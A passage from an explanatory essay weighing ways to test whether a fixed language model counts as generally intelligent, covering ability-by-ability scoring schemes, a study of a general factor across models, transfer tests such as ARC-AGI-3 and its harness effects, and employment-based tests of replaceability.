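| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
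| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for long-term memory storage matters most for a fixed model. A system earns these points by remembering things like the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a novel draft it read the day before, or a balance sheet format the user explained earlier in the week. Retrieval is a separate domain that covers how quickly and accurately a system can use what it already knows. Both models got 4% in retrieval for fluency and nothing for avoiding invented facts.

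Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as workarounds for missing memory, so a fixed model that relies on them cannot get full marks for storage. A model that gets no marks for storage can score at most 90% overall, so it can't be AGI by this definition however good it becomes at everything else. They suggest that adding a small module whose weights keep changing with experience might solve this, but the system would then no longer be fixed.

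Like any average, the total of 57% has the weakness of depending on the weights given to its parts. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest, it would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

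Weighting the domains equally also gives some individual tests strange weights. Working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, counts for 1% of the total. Speed with a mouse also counts for 1%, and the examiner might test it by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything the test covers, and having a college degree is not enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%, so a model that scores 85% isn't necessarily less able than they are.

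The test specifies tasks but lets the evaluator choose the questions. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for particular questions, but two evaluators might give the same model different scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The often-quoted 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from 2025, and we can't infer Astra's score from it.

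### How the rule for combining scores decides the verdict

Suppose a test covers four abilities. One system scores 90, 90, 90 and 0, and another scores 60 on all four. Which one is better depends on how we combine the scores:

| Rule | 90, 90, 90, 0 | 60, 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 67.5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 60 |
| Number of scores of at least 80 | 3 | 0 |

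The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. The uneven system ranks higher under two of these rules and lower under the other two.

Choosing a rule means assuming something about the tasks. If each score is read as a percentage chance of success, and every task needs just one of the four abilities, picked at random, the uneven system succeeds 67.5% of the time and the even one 60%. If every task needs all four, the uneven system always fails and the even one succeeds about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A fixed model that answers unrelated questions is roughly in the first situation, while one that runs a project for a year is closer to the second, because most of what it does depends on remembering what happened earlier.

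The rule for combining scores also determines how much other disputes matter. Suppose the uneven system's zero is for long-term memory, and an evaluator raises it to 20 because the system can keep written notes. Its average rises by 5 points, to 72.5. Its geometric mean rises from 0 to about 62, which puts it ahead of the even system. Under the geometric mean, the ranking of the two systems could therefore depend on whether notes count as memory.

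Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores from ten domains but warn against relying on the average. They say that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so evaluators should report all ten scores. They compare the mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. If they took that comparison literally and used the lowest score, the measure would be too harsh to track progress, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. A geometric mean would have the same problem.

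*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes an AI agent's worst result in each family. To reach a given level, the agent must pass that level's threshold for every family, so a high score in one cannot make up for a failure in another. At the paper's "AGI" level, the agent must also keep improving itself without help. A fixed model could do that only through its notes, tools and saved skills.

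Thresholds seem the most sensible of these rules for judging general intelligence. Calling a system general suggests that it has no enormous gaps, and an average can't rule those out. But using thresholds makes the result depend even more on which families are included, since adding one family in which fixed models do badly is enough to make all those models fail.

### Comparing a model with people, ability by ability

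In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present Google DeepMind's newer framework. They list ten faculties that they think a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable, and they don't combine the scores into a single total. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

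An evaluator would test the system on tasks that are new to it for each faculty, and an independent party would check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the evaluator would report the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues include learning (acquiring something new) and memory (keeping it) as separate faculties. They note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and say that a system must retain new knowledge and skills over time for its behaviour to be truly robust and adaptive. On this they agree with Hendrycks and colleagues.

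Burnell and colleagues differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on what counts as remembering. Burnell and colleagues want to test how well a system keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses, and to test the whole system along with its built-in tools. A fixed model with a good notebook could therefore get a respectable score for memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the notebook as a way of hiding a gap in the model's memory. Burnell and colleagues recognise that their approach could be too generous. If a model can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, they write, the test measures searching. As a minimum safeguard, they would give the people in the comparison the same tools, which seems fair.

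In their view, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks, while a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations.

Few people are probably above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. More than nine people in ten would therefore have at least one of the weaknesses that this framework is used to find in a machine. So one below-median score doesn't show that a model lacks general intelligence, although a score near zero might.

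So far this is only a plan for a test. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of imaginary systems, and they say existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A verdict about fixed models depends more on learning than on any other faculty.

### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

The choice of tasks would matter less if models that did well on one kind of task also did well on the others. People show this pattern. Those with larger vocabularies tend to be better at puzzles and at remembering lists. Psychologists explain part of this pattern by a general factor, a single number for each person that partly predicts performance on all the tests.

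In their 2024 paper *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern among models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed those that were too similar to others. That left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

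The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, whereas in people it typically accounts for 40% to 50%. Models with more weights tended to score higher on this factor (a correlation of 0.54), though extra weights helped less as models got larger.

So the models' abilities on these tests are related. But the tests were fairly similar. All used text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, and they avoid calling the factor artificial general intelligence. They also had no really good test of fluid reasoning.

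They leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that the models accumulated in training. Achievement is quite plausible, because training a larger model on more text will usually improve its history, law and algebra together, much as a longer education improves a student's marks in most subjects. Dhar and colleagues make a related objection to general factors of any kind. Scores can be correlated because the tests need overlapping skills, without any single ability behind them. For example, a model that misreads questions will lose marks on all 12 tests.

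After IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested telling the difference by having experts on human intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for the computer. In the harder version, the programmers could supply only general algorithms beforehand, so the computer would have to organise the information itself. Ilić and Gignac think that language models may have met this standard to some extent, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. They add that the models still often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases and make errors that people of fairly low ability would avoid.

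A general factor describes differences between models, so an ability that every fixed model lacks has no effect on it. If all 591 models had scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory storage test, those scores would not have correlated with anything, because they would not have varied. The general factor could therefore be extremely strong even if every model had the same serious gap.

### Abilities that do not fit on one scale

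An ordinary IQ test, which people sometimes suggest giving to models, can't by itself show that a model is generally intelligent. In 2003, long before large language models, Pritam Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that did well on IQ tests, and nobody took it to be generally intelligent. IQ tests are informative about people because people who are good at the puzzles are usually good at many other things, but a program written to solve the puzzles need not be good at anything else.

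In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and reject the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as using information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they think there are far too many possible goals and environments for anyone to weight them without being arbitrary. If one reasonable formula gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another equally reasonable one will give it a very different score.

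Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that we have no good reason to weight tasks by what people are good at. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by how well we cope in the sea. They expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, with superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman ability in others, and surprising errors even where it is strong.

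They are right that no single number is correct, but some comparisons don't need one. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting of the domains would put GPT-4 ahead. Choosing weights becomes a serious problem when each side is better at something, as when we compare fixed models with people. For example, a model may know far more law than any lawyer but, unlike a lawyer, remember nothing about a client from the day before.

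Human tasks are also a reasonable choice when the question itself compares a model with humans, such as whether it has the range of abilities of an educated adult. The choice is misleading only if someone then treats the answer as a claim about intelligence in general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that an error a child would avoid does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. This weakens Toby Walsh's remark that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't, since a few silly mistakes are compatible with great breadth. Their view is less useful for defending a model that cannot retain anything it learns, because that limitation predictably affects a large class of tasks.

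### Whether current models are already broad enough

In their Nature article, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current models have enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent. Depth here is roughly what Morris and colleagues call performance. Chen and his co-authors reject any exact threshold, so they need only show that the models are clear examples of general intelligence, as people are, without saying how many abilities are enough.

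Henry Molaison's case supports part of their argument. His amnesia would have lost him most of the marks for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so he could never have scored 100%. If he was still generally intelligent, a near-zero storage score alone can't disqualify a model, and requiring full marks in every domain is too strict.

But Molaison's other abilities were those of an ordinary adult, so the comparison supports the case for a model only if its other scores are good too. GPT-5 scored less than half marks for working memory, visual processing and speed, as well as for storage. The argument from breadth and depth is much stronger for newer models if they have closed most of those gaps, but nobody has yet published the scores that would show whether they have.

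Gary Marcus, who wrote a reply to the Nature article with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, has long asked for more than breadth. In 2022 he defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", as quoted by Morris and colleagues. A list of abilities can easily leave out reliability. A model that answers a type of legal question correctly nine times in ten would pass most tests of that ability, but a client who needs twenty correct answers would get all twenty only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if the errors were independent.

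Marcus also proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues welcomed having a concrete test. They thought failing some of the tasks might show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted that passing all five would show that it was one. The cooking task needs a robot body, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

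The later list from Marcus and Miles Brundage requires success on any eight of its ten varied tasks. This sensibly allows for uneven abilities, since few people could do all ten. But if only one or two of the tasks depended on lasting learning, a fixed model could fail them completely and still pass.

Another weakness of any public list as a test of breadth is that developers can train a model specifically for the ten tasks. The model might then succeed on all ten without being able to do an eleventh. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep their test questions private. That prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar questions. Evaluators could not tell from a high score how much of the model's breadth came from that training.

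## Testing by transfer to unfamiliar tasks

A transfer test uses tasks that differ in kind from anything in a system's training. A system that succeeds can't be relying on a skill it learned for that task, so its success is evidence of a more general ability.

Tasks that are unfamiliar to a fixed language model are hard to find. Its training text covers much of what people have written, along with exercises that the developer generated. A puzzle that seems original to its inventor may closely resemble one in an old magazine or on a forgotten web page. People have read far less, so a task can be new to the people being compared with the model but familiar to the model.

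### Kinds of novelty

A task can be new in several ways. A new instance of a known task has different details but needs only the usual method. Probably nobody has ever added 48,210,967,335 to 90,774,128,006, but anyone who can add can do it. We can infer from a correct answer that the system has a method and hasn't just memorised sums.

A task that combines known parts in a new way requires the system to work out how those parts interact. Suppose a player knows 200 game mechanics, such as keys that open doors and blocks that slide until they hit a wall. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three of them, so she could play new games for the rest of her life without meeting a new mechanic. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a real case, in which the business professor Ethan Mollick showed the company's GPT-5.6 Sol winning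 a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. That game came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have read about it, but it could have read a great deal about the original Slay the Spire.

A new kind of task requires a method the system doesn't have and can't easily put together from methods it does have. Calculus was probably such a task for most mathematicians in 1650. Undisputed examples are rare, because whether a task counts as new depends on how finely we divide methods into parts. If "compare two numbers" counts as a part, every computer game is a combination of known parts. Chollet's measure of generalisation difficulty avoids this problem by treating novelty as a matter of degree, but to calculate it for a language model we would need to know what the model had already learned.

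### Environments generated by a computer

A computer can generate unfamiliar tasks. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that uses such tasks and was meant to work for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. Dowe had helped write the small program that did well on IQ tests, so he knew how easily a specialised program could score highly on tests made for humans without having general intelligence.

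The test builds on Legg and Hutter's framework of agents and environments. It uses rewards instead of instructions, because an examiner cannot explain a task to an ape. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot be computed, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a sample of environments and a computable measure of complexity. They want environments that react at once, distinguish between better and worse agents, and have balanced expected scores, so that averaging the scores is fair. They also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do.

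Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test adjusts its difficulty to the examinee's level, as some computerised exams do. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

A fixed model can take the test if the record of its actions and rewards stays in its context window. A good score would show that it can learn from feedback without changing its weights. But if developers have the generator, they can train on millions of its environments, and every environment in the test then becomes a new instance of a known task. Garg and colleagues' transformer was excellent at new puzzles for this reason.

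Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define general intelligence as being good at whatever environments a generator produces, provided that the generator can produce any computable environment and isn't biased towards some family of them. How the system became good at them doesn't matter. This reasoning doesn't apply to the more practical versions of the test, which draw on narrower classes such as mazes containing other agents, because a model could do well on those by becoming an expert on mazes.

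### A board game that nobody has played

One proposal from online debates about AI risk is to have a person invent a board game about as complex as chess and explain the rules to the model in text, with pictures if the model accepts them. People who have never seen the game learn it from the same explanation. The proposer predicted that a system without general intelligence would play worse than the average human beginner.

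He had doubts about his own test, because testers would have to specify how complex the game must be and how much it must differ from all existing games, and nobody knows in which directions a model generalises easily. He thought of general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and hoped that researchers would eventually find it by examining the inside of the network.

A fixed model can take the test, because it can hold the rules and several games in its context window. But the test needs many human players. If the model wins 12 of its first 20 games against beginners, that could easily be luck, because an equally matched player would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time. The same player would win 60 or more out of 100 games less than 3% of the time. Since each person is a first-time player only once, a 100-game test needs 100 beginners to play one game each.

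The tester also has to decide whether the model may write code. Programs that search through possible moves can play many board games given only the rules, and a model that wrote one might beat every beginner without learning what makes a position strong. Steven Byrnes would probably give the model some credit for writing the program, since he expects a general system to build specialised tools. It would be fairest to run the test both with and without code and report the two results separately.

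### Discoveries made after a cut-off date

Developers could also train a model only on texts from before a certain date, then ask it to work out something that people discovered later. For example, they might ask a model trained on texts up to the end of 1904 to work out special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

A cutoff date for the training texts rules out copying only if no later writing gets in. Old books come with modern introductions, and libraries misdate some scans. The examiner can also give away part of the discovery, for example by asking what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer, which was one of Einstein's central ideas. And if the model produces 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has contributed much of the discovery.

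Success without such help would be impressive, although people could still argue about what kind of novelty it involved, because Hendrik Lorentz had already published many of the equations in 1904. Since almost every physicist alive at the time failed too, a failure would mean little. Smaller discoveries, like those a competent researcher makes every year, would be a fairer test.

This design doesn't exclude fixed models either, because the weights stop changing at the cut-off date and the discovery must happen during use. But the developer has to train a model specially for the test, on far less text than a current model gets, so the result would be evidence about a training method and only indirectly about a released model such as GPT-6 Astra.

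### Learning from raw signals

The most radical way to ensure that a task is unfamiliar is to forbid prior training altogether, as the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (*AGITB*; Šprogar, 2025) does. It feeds a system a stream of binary inputs, and the system must predict the next one. An input might have ten bits, six for a tiny image and four for sound. The system has to find the repeating pattern from the stream alone.

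A system must meet all thirteen of AGITB's requirements. Before its first input, it must be empty and predict an empty input. Every input must change its internal state, and the order of inputs must matter. It must adapt to patterns of different lengths and cope better with disrupted inputs than a system that has not adapted.

A released language model cannot pass AGITB, because its training has already shaped its predictions. If we overlook that and treat the text in its context window as its internal state, each new input changes the state, as AGITB requires. But AGITB also requires two systems with different pasts to remain different even after a long run of identical inputs. Two copies of a fixed model without notes fail this requirement, because they are in the same state once the identical inputs fill the window.

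However, an adult volunteer also brings a lifetime of experience to the test, so could hardly count as empty. Šprogar claims that humans pass all the tests but accepts that nobody can verify this directly, because the tests compare internal states. Some requirements concern resemblance to the brain more than ability. Neurons need a short rest after firing, so a system fails if it can learn a pattern in which the same bit is on twice in a row. Passing AGITB might show that a system has a useful basic learning mechanism, but a language model's failure is no evidence about its general intelligence.

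### The ARC puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI series is the most extensive attempt at a transfer test so far, with three versions, human comparisons and results for many models. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as colouring in the inside of every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic ideas such as object, inside and number, so extensive reading should help very little.

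ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a set of possible actions, but gets no instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, which object they control and how to win. Later levels of a game recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers use to test models, and 55 for a competition. Keeping most of the games private prevents developers from training on the exact games used in the tests.

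To get human baselines, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public whom it had not chosen for any skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, then scores the AI on each level it completes as

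level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

with a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. A level that it doesn't complete earns nothing, and later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them. The square makes it costly to try everything until something works.

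ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game has been solved by at least some people, though many players may have failed at some of them. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. This is low because unfinished levels count as zero and the formula penalises slow players heavily. An AI that scores 60% may therefore be doing better than a typical person, though well short of the baseline.

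The baseline has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to match than the median. The change complicates comparisons with earlier scores, but it can't explain much of the improvement since then. The best score rose from 0.37% in that report to 62.7% on the organisers' usual setup by September, a factor of about 170. Because the formula squares the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions, the new baseline would have to allow about 13 times as many actions as the old one to produce that rise alone.

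### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised paper. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, roughly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September.

ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported scores for several newer models at the same time. The December figures in this table come from that one news report, so they are less certain than the others.

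| Month | Model | Usual harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Comparing scores across the two columns is a mistake, and it was a common one in September. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. On the usual harness, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol.

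### One set of weights, two kinds of memory

OpenAI had already investigated the harness in July to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One full picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 pictures.

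OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, had the system summarise the older part instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI stands to gain from this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

ARC Prize ran Astra on those tests with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort on each harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

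| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were the same in every run, so the gap comes from the information the network received between moves. When part of a game's record was dropped, the model lost some of what it had learned about that game. More thinking helped a great deal when the harness discarded most of the model's thinking, but made almost no difference when the harness kept it. Among the games that Astra solved under both setups, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't keep rediscovering the same rules.

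In the top row, the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points, even though a model with no reasoning effort should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the rest of the conversation. On the Standard harness, the model also scored much higher with no effort than with low effort, possibly because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its working into its notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

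ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that it gives the model all the information needed to solve each game. The model only has to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to do this. On that view, Astra's missing 37 points reflect poor note-taking, which is a weakness in a system that depends on notes. But the human testers could remember their recent thoughts without writing them down, so the Provider Adapter seems to be the fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is more informative about long projects, where the record will be too long for any context window and the model has to choose what to save.

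François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and not developed for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark's format. A test with Duke University shows why. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Why a low score may mislead

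A system can fail a transfer test for reasons unrelated to learning. People see an ARC game as a picture, whereas OpenAI's models received it as text. When a grid 64 cells wide is written out row by row, each cell comes 64 places after the one above it, so the symbols for a vertical wall are far apart. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning.

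ARC Prize had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke result, reasoning that if Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on one game, it could perceive the games well enough. That score is weak evidence, because a harness built for a particular game can handle much of the perception for the model. Astra's near-perfect scores are better evidence that text input doesn't prevent a strong model from learning the games, though it may still hold back weaker ones.

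Scores also depend on how much effort testers allow. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so a tester who used only the low setting would have badly underestimated it. The scoring rule can also understate success. An AI that completed every level of every game but took five times as many actions as the baseline would score 4%.

The benchmark's history also shows that a low score on one setup cannot establish whether fixed models in general lack an ability. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three systematic patterns of error. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it traced much of the confusion to the harness. The earlier models may well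 have had the faults that ARC Prize described, but within six months of the benchmark's launch, a fixed model had nearly a full score.

### Why a high score falls short of proof

Astra's result is strong evidence that a fixed model can learn something unfamiliar during use. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many on average. A system that tried actions at random until something worked could not do that. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient even after AI could solve the games. The result counts against the claim that fixed models cannot acquire new skills from little experience, at least for skills they can learn in one session.

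ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a full score would not be proof. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs each benchmark to expose a remaining gap between AI and people, so a model could close that gap and still have others. Unlike many tasks outside games, the games in the benchmark have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance.

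Practice on similar games is a further problem. The 110 hidden games are new to a model, but a developer can study the 25 public ones and generate thousands more in the same style. After practising on those, a model would face a hidden game as a new combination of known parts, or even as another instance of a familiar type of puzzle. The score doesn't show how much of this practice a model has had. Testers could find out more by keeping a game's rules but changing its form, for example by turning it into a conversation or adding a clock. A model's score should then drop a lot if it had mainly learned this style of game, but only a little if it had learned how to learn.

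The December competition shows how far specialised systems can get. Its entries had to run offline on limited hardware, and many were built for the contest. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is higher than Astra's score on the Standard harness, although the games and conditions differed. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, also gives the 91.25% figure. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Nobody would call such a small network generally intelligent, so a respectable score on unfamiliar puzzles is not enough for general intelligence.

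Astra used experience more efficiently than people did, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet's definition is about, but it was more expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games once each. That is about 27 times the roughly $13 per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its human testers, before bonuses.

The games' most important limitation as a test of a fixed model is that they are short. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. A model that forgot each game as soon as it ended could still get full marks, because the score doesn't depend on using what it learned in one game to play the next. The games also don't test the slow, cumulative learning that Byrnes thinks fixed models cannot do. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with original ideas. Testing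 Byrnes's claim would require a game that takes people a month to learn.

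## Testing by whether the model could replace a human worker

Replaceability is the ability to take over a person's job after the same instructions and training. A tester can establish it under controlled conditions, but employers' decisions about whether to replace workers don't show what a system can do. The law might require a hospital to employ a human pharmacist even if a model could do all of the pharmacist's work, and a company might replace its receptionists with a phone menu that callers dislike.

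Jobs also last much longer than the games of ARC-AGI-3, so they can test the slow accumulation of experience that those games leave out.

### Nilsson's employment test

The best-known test of this kind is the employment test, which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed as a replacement for the Turing test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he suggests measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample included meeting planners, housekeeping cleaners, financial examiners, programmers and roofers' helpers. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than Ben Goertzel's, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

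The fraction of human work a machine can do depends on whether we count occupations or jobs. Suppose a town has 90 cleaners, nine clerks and one surveyor. A machine that can do everything except cleaning can do two-thirds of the occupations but only 10% of the jobs.

A high fraction wouldn't show that any one system is general, either, because a thousand special-purpose machines could each do one job. Nilsson saw this problem and argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that can learn and be taught to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the new jobs they retrained for.

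It is unclear whether a fixed model is "educable" in Nilsson's sense. A model that reads a training manual and then does the job has in some sense learned the job, even if the manual has to stay in its context window. If the developer has to retrain the model for each new job, each retrained model is closer to the special-purpose systems Nilsson wanted to avoid.

### Which human the model has to match

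OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This resembles Nilsson's test, but it requires a system to outperform people, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. It also doesn't mention teaching, so a fixed model could satisfy it with skills from its original training. "Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a model that needs someone to divide up its work and check every step. "Most" economically valuable work could be measured by occupations, hours or wages, and if physical work counts, a language model without a robot body can't do much of that work.

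The definition also leaves open which people the system must outperform. Suppose a model scores 70 on a set of bookkeeping tasks. The table gives invented scores for four possible standards.

| Human standard | Score | What a model that matched it could do |
|---|---:|---|
| Average adult without training | 15 | Work that nobody would pay for |
| Median adult after a month's training | 50 | A trainee's work |
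| Professional bookkeeper | 80 | An experienced employee's work |
| Best bookkeeper in the country | 98 | Any bookkeeper's work |

The model meets the first two standards but not the others, so two people who agree on its score could still disagree about whether it can replace a bookkeeper.

Some people in online debates favour comparing the model with a person who has had a month's training. This suits the question of general intelligence fairly well, because it gives people credit for being able to learn. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model could do a job, because a month is plenty of training for many receptionists but far too little for a surgeon.

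The natural standard for replacing a worker is that of a professional in the same job. But no human could meet that standard in every occupation, working as a lawyer, a roofer, a programmer and a sound engineer. A model could therefore fail to replace most professionals and still be generally intelligent. If it could replace nearly all of them, that would be very strong evidence of breadth, unless it had learned each job separately in training.

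### What a worker learns in the job

Employers rarely expect a new employee to be fully useful on the first day. Suppose a model performs at a constant 80, while a new employee starts at 50, gains 3 points a week and stops improving at 95.

| Week | Model | Employee that week | Employee's average so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 59 | 54.5 |
| 11 | 80 | 80 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 80 | 95 | 72.5 |
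| 24 | 80 | 95 | 80.0 |
| 26 | 80 | 95 | 81.2 |

In a four-week trial, the model would average 80 and the employee 54.5. The employee's weekly score reaches the model's in week 11, but their average since the start doesn't catch up until week 24. Over 26 weeks the employee averages about 81, slightly ahead of the model, and the lead keeps growing after that. If people in this job usually leave within five months, the employer does better with the model.

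The result is also sensitive to small amounts of learning by the model. If saved notes raised its performance by half a point a week, it would average about 86 over the 26 weeks and win comfortably.

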